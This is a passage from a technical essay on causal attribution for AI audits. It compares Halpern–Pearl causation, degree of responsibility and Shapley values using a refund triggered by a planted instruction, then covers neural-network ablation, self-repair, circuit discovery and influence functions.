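The restriction has a drawback in the OR case, where only the pair of texts counts as a cause. Deleting either the instruction or the note while the other is frozen in place leaves the refund standing, so neither text is a cause by itself. Halpern calls each text "part of a cause" and says that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts. In the AND case, each text is a cause, and AC3 rules out the pair. The modified definition therefore distinguishes redundant causes from joint ones, whereas the two earlier versions count each text as a cause in both cases.

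Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, work with sequences of actions instead, which are closer to an agent's log. Roughly, their primary cause is the action that made the outcome true, after which it stayed true. They verify it with a modified but-for test that removes the action together with any others it preempted. Earlier actions that made the primary cause possible count as indirect causes. In one example, a power plant's cooling system fails, someone fixes it, and it fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the system being broken at the end, but the repair also counts as a cause because the system had to be working before it could fail again. An auditor who wanted to know what went wrong would need another way to exclude the repair.

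### Degree of responsibility

These definitions treat a voter who helped to win an election 11–0 in the same way as one whose vote decided it, or nearly so. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number that distinguishes them. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

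If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6–5, the result depends on each of the six votes for Mr. B, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If Mr. B wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If he wins 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

In the OR case of the refund, the outcome depends on the instruction only after the auditor deletes the note, and vice versa. That is one change, so each text scores 1/2. In the AND case, the outcome depends on each text from the start, so each scores 1. The scores aren't shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 1 in the OR case, 2 in the AND case, and 11/6 for the eleven voters in the unanimous election.

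Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If a program must reach a certain condition at some point, and three of its states satisfy that requirement, each state has a degree of 1/3. The program would still meet the requirement if any two of those states failed to satisfy it. This redundancy is undesirable when a harmful text has a low score, because other texts would also have to be removed before the harm stopped.

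Preemption makes the score less definite. Freezing a variable at its factual value does not count as a change, so Suzy's throw has a degree of 1. But in the frozen scenario, Billy throws accurately and misses. If the investigator rules that out as unreasonable, they must instead suppose that Billy does not throw, which is a change and lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) uses a version suited to the modified definition, which counts the variables in the cause and the frozen variables together. The scores are still 1/2 and 1/2 in the OR case and 1 and 1 in the AND case, but Suzy gets 1/2 without any judgment about what is reasonable.

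Halpern admits that the definition is naive. It counts changes regardless of their size. Suppose two voters support Mr. B, one with 1,000 votes that can be split and the other with a single vote. The second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because one change in how the first voter splits the 1,000 votes could make the single vote decisive. Halpern considers weighting the variables, making the score fall exponentially with k, or counting how many different changes would make a vote decisive. He cites experiments suggesting that people take the number of such changes into account. Chockler and Halpern also define blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew.

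### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to work out what each player in a cooperative game could expect to receive. To apply it here, treat the parts of a run as players and let v(S) be the outcome when only the parts in the set S are present. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the value of part i among n parts as

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

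where the sum runs over every set S that contains i. The second bracket is an ordinary removal effect, measured with only the members of S present. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which i arrives immediately after the other members of S.

The formula looks arbitrary, but it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists them in one common form:

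- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the outcome with every part present.
- **Symmetry:** parts that play the same role get the same value.
- **Null player:** a part that never makes a difference gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if we add two outcome measures together, each part's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Neyman proved that the axioms determine the value even if we apply them only to games built from the subgames of a single game, which is reassuring for an investigator with only one agent to study.

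With two texts, there are two orders to average over. In the OR case, whichever text comes first produces the refund and the second adds nothing, so each text gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. In the AND case, the first text adds nothing and the second produces the refund, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2.

The axioms require the same values in both cases. The texts play symmetric roles, so their values must be equal, and the values must add up to one refund. Similarly, if a planted message has five sentences, each has a Shapley value of 1/5, whether any one of them would persuade the agent or the agent needs all five. Each sentence's degree of responsibility, however, is 1/5 if any one is enough and 1 if all five are needed.

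Each cell in the table gives the instruction's score first and the note's second. The NESS row assumes causal sufficiency, and the responsibility row allows the frozen scenario.

| | OR: either text suffices | AND: the refund takes both | Preemption: the agent pays before reading the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| NESS test | cause, cause | cause, cause | cause, not a cause |
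| Modified Halpern–Pearl | part of a cause, part of a cause | cause, cause | cause, not a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

A company that saw only the Shapley values would know that both texts can matter, which removing one text at a time would not show in the OR case. But it would not know what to fix, because filtering out planted instructions would have prevented the refund in the AND case, while in the OR case someone would also have had to correct the note.

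An auditor can distinguish the OR case from the AND case using the same runs that produce the Shapley values. The calculation starts with the outcome with both texts, subtracts the outcome with each text alone, and adds the outcome with neither. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the OR case and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 in the AND case. A negative result indicates redundancy, and a positive one indicates a joint cause. Averaging discards this difference, so an auditor who reports Shapley values should also report the outcomes of the runs.

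### Combinations that never occurred

The preemption column of the table shows a more serious problem with the Shapley value. It assigns the note half the responsibility for a refund that the agent had already paid when it opened the note. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with the same structure, in which an imaginary bank checks the credit scores of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is turned down. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, tends to divide responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit, although the bank never looked at her credit.

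The Shapley value gives this answer because it averages over runs that did not happen, such as one in which the bank considers a man with Alice's credit. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition holds fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. If she had been a man and had still not failed one, the bank would have given her the loan, so under this definition her gender was the cause.

*Shapley Value* (Hart, 1987) describes the Shapley value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. It was not designed to reconstruct a particular event. Averaging over the possible combinations makes sense if the company wants to know which kind of text to guard against in future, when either might appear without the other. The weights should then reflect how likely each combination is, but the Shapley formula gives every order the same weight.

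The rival definitions also rely on imaginary runs. The modified definition freezes variables only at their actual values, but the resulting run can still be as unreal as any in the Shapley average, as when a man with bad credit somehow does not fail the bank's check. The modified definition does restrict the analysis to the route the process actually took, and an auditor needs that restriction to explain one refund.

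### Which variables belong in the model

Every verdict so far depends on the causal model. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the shattering, the equations are the same as in the OR case, and nothing in the model distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Adding the variables for the hits makes Suzy's throw the cause.

Adding variables can also change a verdict when nothing about the world seems to have changed. We can adapt Halpern's forest fire example to the refund. In the OR case, the agent has read both texts before it pays. We add a variable N, which is 1 if the note is present and the instruction is absent, and let R be the larger of A and N. Every combination of texts gives the same outcome as before. But if we freeze N at its factual value of 0 and delete the instruction, there is no refund, so the instruction is now a cause and the note is not even part of one.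 Adding the mirror-image variable instead would reverse the verdict.

Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the variables can take. Halpern takes a case from Wright in which one factory discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause an injury. Under the updated definition, the second factory's discharge is a cause if the first could have discharged 4 units, but not if the first could only have discharged 0 or 15. Under the modified definition, only the larger discharge is a cause. Halpern notes, in a similar case, that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause too.

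Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model better describes the situation. After a drunk 18-year-old dies in a car crash, a road engineer may look at the sharp curve and a politician at the drinking age, and both can learn something useful. He also says that anyone who claims preemption should be able to point to a variable that would have had a different value if the backup had caused the outcome. In a shooting, that variable might be the side the bullet entered from.

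That requirement is the stronger part of his defence. The agent's log records the order in which it read the texts and paid, and anyone can check it. The variable N only restates which texts were present, so it gives no reason to prefer one cause over the other. An auditor who could add such variables freely could choose which cause to blame. For an audit, it would be safer to tie each variable to something in the record and settle the list before running any tests.

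### Equations that look the same

Even a model that everyone accepts may leave something out, because different cases can have equations of the same form. The victim survives if the bodyguard gives the antidote or there is no poison, just as the window breaks if either rock hits it. Under the modified definition, the unneeded antidote and the absence of poison are together a cause of the victim's survival, and each is part of a cause. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable but accepts that intuitions differ.

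To address this, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the situation it produces is at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote matters only if someone poisons the coffee and nobody supplies an antidote. That situation is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. A run with neither a planted instruction nor a mistaken note is more normal than the actual run, so both texts still count as causes.

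This gives sensible answers here, but the ranking needs a source, and using company policy raises the same difficulty as the gardener's broken norm. Even if the ranking is accepted, it can give the wrong answer. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the left-hand track to the right-hand one, the two tracks meet again further on, and both are blocked. The earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions make the switch a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because it would have mattered if the left-hand track had been clear. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the ranking does not exclude that contingency. The modified definition avoids the problem without a ranking. Blanchard and Schaffer object more generally that theories with a normality ranking still face counterexamples and are open to new ones.

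### A theory without contingencies

Andreas and Guenther reject testing for dependence under contingencies. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. Both tracks are clear, so the train would arrive either way, and flipping the switch should not count as a cause of the arrival. But if the model has variables for which track the train took, we can hold fixed that it did not take the left-hand track and imagine the switch in its original position. The train then takes neither track and does not arrive, so the modified definition counts flipping the switch as a cause. Halpern would appeal to normality, since it is abnormal for a train not to go where the switch directs it, but Andreas and Guenther think the mistake is holding the track variable fixed at all.

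Their test removes information rather than the cause. It starts with the full description of what happened and deletes facts until the equations no longer determine whether the outcome occurred. It then adds the suspected cause back. If the outcome now follows, and would still follow with any of the other facts fixed at their actual values, the suspected cause produced it. A further condition excludes suspected causes, such as switches, whose absence would have produced the outcome in the same way.

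In the OR case, we delete the facts about both texts and the refund, then restore the instruction. The refund follows, so the instruction is a cause, and so is the note by the same reasoning. In the AND case, we keep the note, delete the facts about the instruction and the refund, and then restore the instruction. The refund follows again, so the instruction is a cause here too. In the preemption case, restoring the note does not produce the refund if we also keep the fact that the note triggered no payment, so the note is not a cause.

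The theory's verdicts are intuitive for all three versions of the refund, the switch and the hiker. It does not help with the antidote, whose equations still match those of the rocks. Andreas and Guenther acknowledge this, and suspect that the theory needs a distinction between events and absences, not a ranking of what is normal. Each text and the pair are causes under the theory in both the OR and AND cases, so a company deciding what to fix would still need the removal results.

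### The cost of a verdict

With two texts, a person can check every combination by hand. But if a run has 30 variables besides the suspected cause, AC2 allows 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) choices of which to freeze.

There is probably no general shortcut. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that deciding whether something is a cause under the original definition is NP-complete if every variable has only two values. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. With more than two values, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. They also proved that the updated definition puts the problem in a class they call D₂ᵖ, which is similarly hard.

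Causes are easier to check under the modified definition, but the problem is still hard. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete. For a set of variables, the investigator must also show that no smaller set is enough, which makes the problem complete for the class D₁ᵖ. Finding the degree of responsibility takes relatively little extra work. Chockler and Halpern show that, given a way to answer the yes-or-no questions, the number needed is proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

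These results describe the worst case, and some kinds of model are much easier to analyze. One example is the fault tree, which engineers use to show how component failures combine, through AND and OR gates, into a system failure. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that the modified definition can be applied to fault trees in polynomial time, while the two earlier versions remain NP-complete. The OR and AND cases of the refund are small fault trees. The preemption case does not fit the standard form, because the note triggers a payment only if an earlier payment is absent.

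Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 20 parts there are 1,048,576 sets to run, so researchers who score training examples or agent steps this way usually estimate the values from a sample.

Urbaniak and colleagues apply sampling to actual causation. The Halpern–Pearl definition requires finding at least one set of variables that, when frozen, reveals a dependence. Their method freezes many randomly chosen sets and averages the results to give each candidate a graded score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. In the bank example, the method ranked Alice's credit above her gender when it froze nothing, but reversed the ranking when it froze facts about the case.

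Sampling can still miss a cause that only a few rare sets reveal. Urbaniak and colleagues concede that finding such a cause may take as long as checking every set. The method also needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened under each change.

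## Removing parts of a neural network

A neural network comes with the causal model that these methods need. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model's input as the background conditions and every number computed inside the model as a variable. The equation for each variable is part of the network, so unlike in the refund example, we don't have to guess it. An investigator can override any of these equations and calculate exactly what follows. But the investigator still has to decide what to put in place of the removed part, and that choice affects what the later parts of the network compute.

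### Overwriting an activation

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads gather information from earlier tokens and MLP layers process it further. Each component adds its output, or activation, to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model rescales this total and turns it into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely. The full computation from input to logits is called a forward pass.

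To ablate a component, an investigator overwrites its activation during a forward pass and lets the rest of the network continue. A standard test is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Setting a component's activation to zero assumes that zero means "no signal". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, accepts this only for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many mostly inactive parts. Replacing the activation with its average assumes that the average is neutral. Mueller repeats an example in which the values of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces.

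Resampling copies the activation from an unrelated text. The component can produce that value, but the rest of the network is processing a different text, so the combination may never occur naturally. Single draws are also noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew values from 15 other prompts for each test and found substantial differences between the draws.

A contrasting input differs from the original only in the feature being studied. For example, the investigator can change the second "John" to "Alice", so that "Mary" is no longer the only sensible answer. This change isolates the parts that respond to the repeated name. A part that does the same work in both sentences, such as registering that a name should come next, will show no effect, so the choice of contrasting input partly defines the task.

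Finally, an investigator can search for the constant value that does the least harm to the model's performance. This assumes that any greater harm would come from the replacement and not from the loss of the component. The constant may be a value that the component never produces.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared three of these choices for finding circuits. It scored circuits of many sizes by how far their behaviour was from the whole model's, so 0 is the best score. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, one fast approximate search scored 0.03 with contrasting inputs, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimised constants. Random circuits scored 0.75.

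However, the scoring also used contrasting inputs, so Mueller and colleagues say the result was to be expected. They then trained a model around a known circuit so they could check the search against the right answer. Searches using averages scored 0.78, those using optimised constants 0.77 and those using contrasting inputs 0.73, where 1 is perfect. At least part of contrasting inputs' large advantage in GPT-2 probably came from using the same method to search and to score.

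### When later parts compensate

An ablation can also have a small effect because the network compensates for the removed part. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, trace the discovery of this effect to research on indirect object identification in GPT-2. Researchers found "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads, which started doing the same when the name movers were removed.

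McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). They used factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researchers ablate the layer and recompute everything after it.

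For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain why it had backups.

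Rushing and Nanda measured the compensation for individual attention heads. The residual stream is a sum, so a head's direct effect on the correct token is its output multiplied by the weights that convert the stream into that token's logit. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resampling usually brings that close to 0, so ΔDE is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An investigator who looked only at the ablation would give the head 0.2, less than half of what it contributed directly.

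Self-repair appeared in several model families on ordinary text, mostly in later layers, but it was partial and erratic. A model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes it overcompensated, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

Some of this compensation involves no backup at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number, S, that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and dividing by a smaller number, S′, raises the logits that remain. When nothing else comes after the head, the change is

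Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the correct token's logit was 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale is therefore enough to roughly produce the result in the worked case. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, rescaling raised the remaining logits on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 99% when they used an average and 100% when they used zeros. They recommend avoiding zeros or keeping the divisor at its original value.

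In another mechanism, neurons partly erase what earlier components wrote. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In one 11,008-neuron layer of Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

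If a backup takes over, removing the component has a small effect even though the component was a real cause, as when Billy pushes the box harder because Suzy has stopped. If a later neuron stops erasing the component's output, the small effect is arguably the better measure, because the component had been causing most of its own contribution to be cancelled. An investigator needs to look at the later components to tell which has happened.

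Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer takes the residual stream as a guess and adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. If a name mover fails to copy the name, the error remains, and a later head that can copy the name can correct it. In support, they report that backup heads start copying names when given the input that name movers normally receive. But they have also informally observed that later heads do not seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, including those that continue repeated patterns.

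They think self-repair threatens circuit research less than it may appear to, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation. Ablation is more likely to misclassify borderline components. All this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards, and compensation varied so much between attention heads that the figures are a poor guide to larger systems.

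### Corrupting a good run and restoring a bad one

Mueller argues that neural networks pose the same problem as the OR case of the refund. If two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, removing just one of them changes little, so a researcher who keeps only neurons whose removal has an effect above some threshold will discard both. Mueller rejects the defence that missing a few components is acceptable, because if networks encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, the omissions will bias what researchers learn about how models work.

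As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components produced the same effect at once and removing any one of them changed nothing. Effects usually added up instead, so each component could be detected by removing it. There was better evidence for backup heads, which compensate when the main head is removed. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the main head and miss its backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly, but if it compensated fully, removing the main head would show no effect either.

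One remedy is to run the test in both directions. Noising starts with a normal run and replaces one part's activation with its value from a contrasting, corrupted run. Denoising starts with the corrupted run and restores one part's normal activation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the two methods find different structures.

When two components feed a third, we can write 1 for a normal activation and 0 for a corrupted one. Noising starts from (1, 1) and changes one input to 0. Like removing one text in the refund case, this has an effect only if the third component needs both inputs. Denoising starts from (0, 0) and changes one input to 1, which switches the third component on only if one input is enough.

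Chen and colleagues also consider components that simply add their inputs. In their toy network, the inputs contribute 1 and 1.5, and both methods detect each of them:

| | AND: needs both | OR: needs either | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one input | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 2.5 → 1.5 or 1 |
| Denoising one input | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 or 1.5 |

Noising tests whether a part is necessary given everything else in the normal run, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient given everything else in the corrupted run.

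Most circuit searches use noising. A greedy search, which tests connections one at a time and permanently removes those that seem not to matter, will find only one input of an OR structure. It discards whichever input it tests first, which makes the other indispensable, so the resulting circuit depends on the order of the search. A faster method that estimates each connection's effect with all the others intact finds neither input.

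Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They classified connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. They tried this on GPT-2 with three search methods and three tasks. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a later year to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted".

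To test completeness, they then removed whole circuits from the network and measured how much performance on the task fell. If a circuit contains every part that matters, the rest of the network should be unable to do the task. At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the combined circuits hurt performance noticeably more than removing circuits found by noising alone. The combined circuits also varied less across 30 repeated searches. The gap was largest for the method that had missed OR connections entirely.

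The structures also fit what researchers already knew about the task. AND connections usually joined heads with different jobs, such as detecting a repeated word and attending to the previous word. OR connections almost always joined heads with the same job, as we would expect of interchangeable parts. But the classification is fragile, because additive connections end up in the wrong group if the two searches keep different numbers of connections. Chen and colleagues therefore made the numbers equal by convention.

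Combining the methods did not significantly improve faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better and that their contribution is mainly theoretical. Adding denoising did clearly help the search that had missed OR connections entirely. Faithfulness generally did not improve because one input of an OR structure is enough to reproduce the output, but a developer who wants to disable a behaviour needs to find all the inputs.

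Even the combined method can miss a backup that stays inactive in the normal run. The backup's normal output carries no signal, so corrupting it removes nothing and restoring it adds nothing. Mueller suggests removing the components already found and searching again, or forcing a high activation into an inactive component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used the first idea to search for backup heads.

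A search can also miss the steps that lead to an important component, because the output can depend on the component, and the component on those steps, without the output depending on the steps. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that the small model Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. It contained a feature that promoted the next number, but nothing that led into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome and found features that detect particular numbers. These fed features that detect lists of numbers, which fed features that detect increasing sequences.

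### Testing many combinations at once

Testing the removal of every set of GPT-2's attention heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead train a description of the network to withstand a huge range of removals, including ones chosen to break it.

Their method divides the network's weight matrices into simple subcomponents, each of which reads one pattern from its input and writes one pattern to its output. A second network predicts how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

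m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can remove it completely, partly or not at all. The aim is for the network's output to stay roughly the same whatever values of r someone chooses.

This is stricter than removing all the supposedly unimportant parts together. Suppose two parts push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to treat both as important. It also can't label two redundant parts both unimportant, because some masks would remove them together. But it can label one important and the other unimportant, and the pressure to use few subcomponents favours this, so the method isn't guaranteed to identify every backup.

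Bushnaq and colleagues sample some masks at random and find others by optimising r to distort the output as much as possible. Training penalises distortion under both kinds of mask. It also penalises using many subcomponents on an input, using any subcomponent on too many inputs, and any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

When applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method left about 10,000 subcomponents in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. With random masks, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 27% of its training.

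Deliberately harmful masks did much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful mask, 3.84 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a great deal.

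Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good description has to survive every possible mask. An adversarial search can combine tiny amounts of interference from many inactive parts into a large effect that would almost never arise otherwise. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which ablations people will realistically perform. That seems reasonable for someone studying the model, but an auditor who must rule out a hidden route to dangerous behaviour would have reason to ask for more robustness.

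### How stable circuits are

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, many of the disagreements Mahale found between analyses of GPT-2 were real contradictions. The most common statement placed the model's behaviour mainly in its early layers (41% of the analyses), and the next most common placed it in the late layers (28%). The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Fixing the evaluation measure reduced the disagreement rate more than fixing any other analytic choice, but only from 73.2% to 59.4%. Holding circuit size constant reduced it to 27.5%. However, circuit size is a result of the analysis, so a regulator could not simply standardise it along with the other settings.

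Mahale also compared the circuits with random ones of the same sizes. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the random circuits looked more consistent, with a disagreement rate of 67.7%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in GPT-2, so all circuits of this kind produce the same statement. With size held constant, the disagreement rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones, so circuit searches do pick up information about the model. The advantage came from circuits of up to 200 connections, and above that size the comparison was not very informative.

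The study covers one model and one task, and over half of the planned analyses produced no circuit. Most of those failures occurred with three of the four evaluation measures, so the fourth accounts for about half of the results.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a reason not to assume that different circuits are different mechanisms. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with common words also worked on rare words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models that used different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the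 difference.

Mahale's circuits do not seem to be interchangeable in this way. After adjusting for how often each circuit was right overall, agreement on which examples they got right was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the inputs and kept the search method, while Mahale changed the method, the replacement rule and the measure of success. Those changes could plausibly matter more than a change of inputs. Even if two circuits did compute the same thing, a company that submitted both to a regulator could still contradict itself about where its model makes a decision.

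### Which claims an ablation supports

Suppose a developer suppresses a pattern of activity inside a model, and the model stops refusing harmful requests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their main example in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. In their view, this kind of experiment supports the claim that intervening at that point changes refusals under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the developer has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

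The developer also needs controls. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers activated what appeared to be the right direction for a known feature and got the behaviour they expected. They then activated a different direction in the same part of the model and got the same behaviour. The effect was real, but it did not show that the feature was responsible. In the refusal example, the developer should suppress other patterns of similar strength and check whether unrelated abilities get worse. Joshi and colleagues would also look for the effect in new types of input.

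They argue that an average effect over many prompts does not show that a component was necessary for the output on a particular prompt. Necessity is a counterfactual claim, which requires a causal model that specifies what else stays fixed. This requirement seems easier to meet for activations than they suggest, because the developer can rerun the same prompt with the component ablated and everything before it unchanged. The result will depend on what replaces the component's output, and later layers may compensate, but the network's own computations provide the equations for the causal model. The requirement is harder to meet for a concept such as honesty, because nobody has established which activations correspond to it.

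Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper described an ablation result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. They inferred the strength of each claim from its wording, so some of the apparent overstatements may reflect the field's conventions more than overconfidence.

Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions that connect an intervention to a causal claim. For activation patching, the general name for copying activations between runs, the assumptions include that the chosen components cover all the causal routes, the measure captures the behaviour of interest, and the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions. They also reviewed 30 papers with a second coder,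 but used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so that review provides little evidence about what the full texts disclose.

Self-repair shows that the assumption about dormant circuits can be false. Researchers can test the assumption by comparing the drop in the logit after ablation to the component's direct contribution, and then checking which later components changed.

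## Removing training data

Ablating an attention head takes one forward pass. To ablate a training example, a developer has to train the model again without it, because the finished network has no separate part that holds the example. Retraining measures the example's total effect, because every later stage of training can respond to the change. It also takes a lot of compute, so most methods in this area estimate the result without retraining.

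### From retraining to influence functions

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example, trains the model again and records the difference. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the effect of removing a set of examples S from a training set D as

I(S) = f(θ without S) − f(θ)

where θ stands for the trained model's parameters and f for whatever the developer wants to explain, such as the model's loss (a measure of its error) on a test question. If S contains one example, this is its leave-one-out effect. A positive effect on the loss means that the example was helping.

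Scoring n examples this way takes at least n + 1 training runs (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024, *Generalized Group Data Attribution*). Influence functions estimate the scores from a single trained model. They come from statistics. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), researchers first used them to find outliers in linear regression.

The derivation uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss. The gradient lists the loss's slope with respect to each parameter. The Hessian is a table of how quickly those slopes change, so it describes how curved the loss is. Removing an example moves the best parameters only slightly when the loss is sharply curved, but much further when it is nearly flat.

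Training looks for the parameters that minimise L(θ), the average loss over N examples. Suppose we reduce the weight of one example z by ε, so that training minimises L(θ) − εℓ(z, θ) instead, where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z. At ε = 0 the example has its full weight, and at ε = 1/N it is gone. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H × dθ/dε = ∇ℓ(z, θ), where H is the Hessian of L. The parameters therefore start to move at a rate of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ). Multiplying by 1/N estimates how far they move when the example is gone, and multiplying by the gradient of f converts that into a change in the outcome:

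I(z) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

A one-parameter model illustrates the approximation's error. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared distance from θ. The best θ is the mean, 4. For the number 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing it will move θ by −6/4, to 2.5. The correct value is 2, the mean of the other three numbers. The prediction is off because the formula extends the effect of a tiny change in weight in a straight line. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted shift would be only 0.1% too small.

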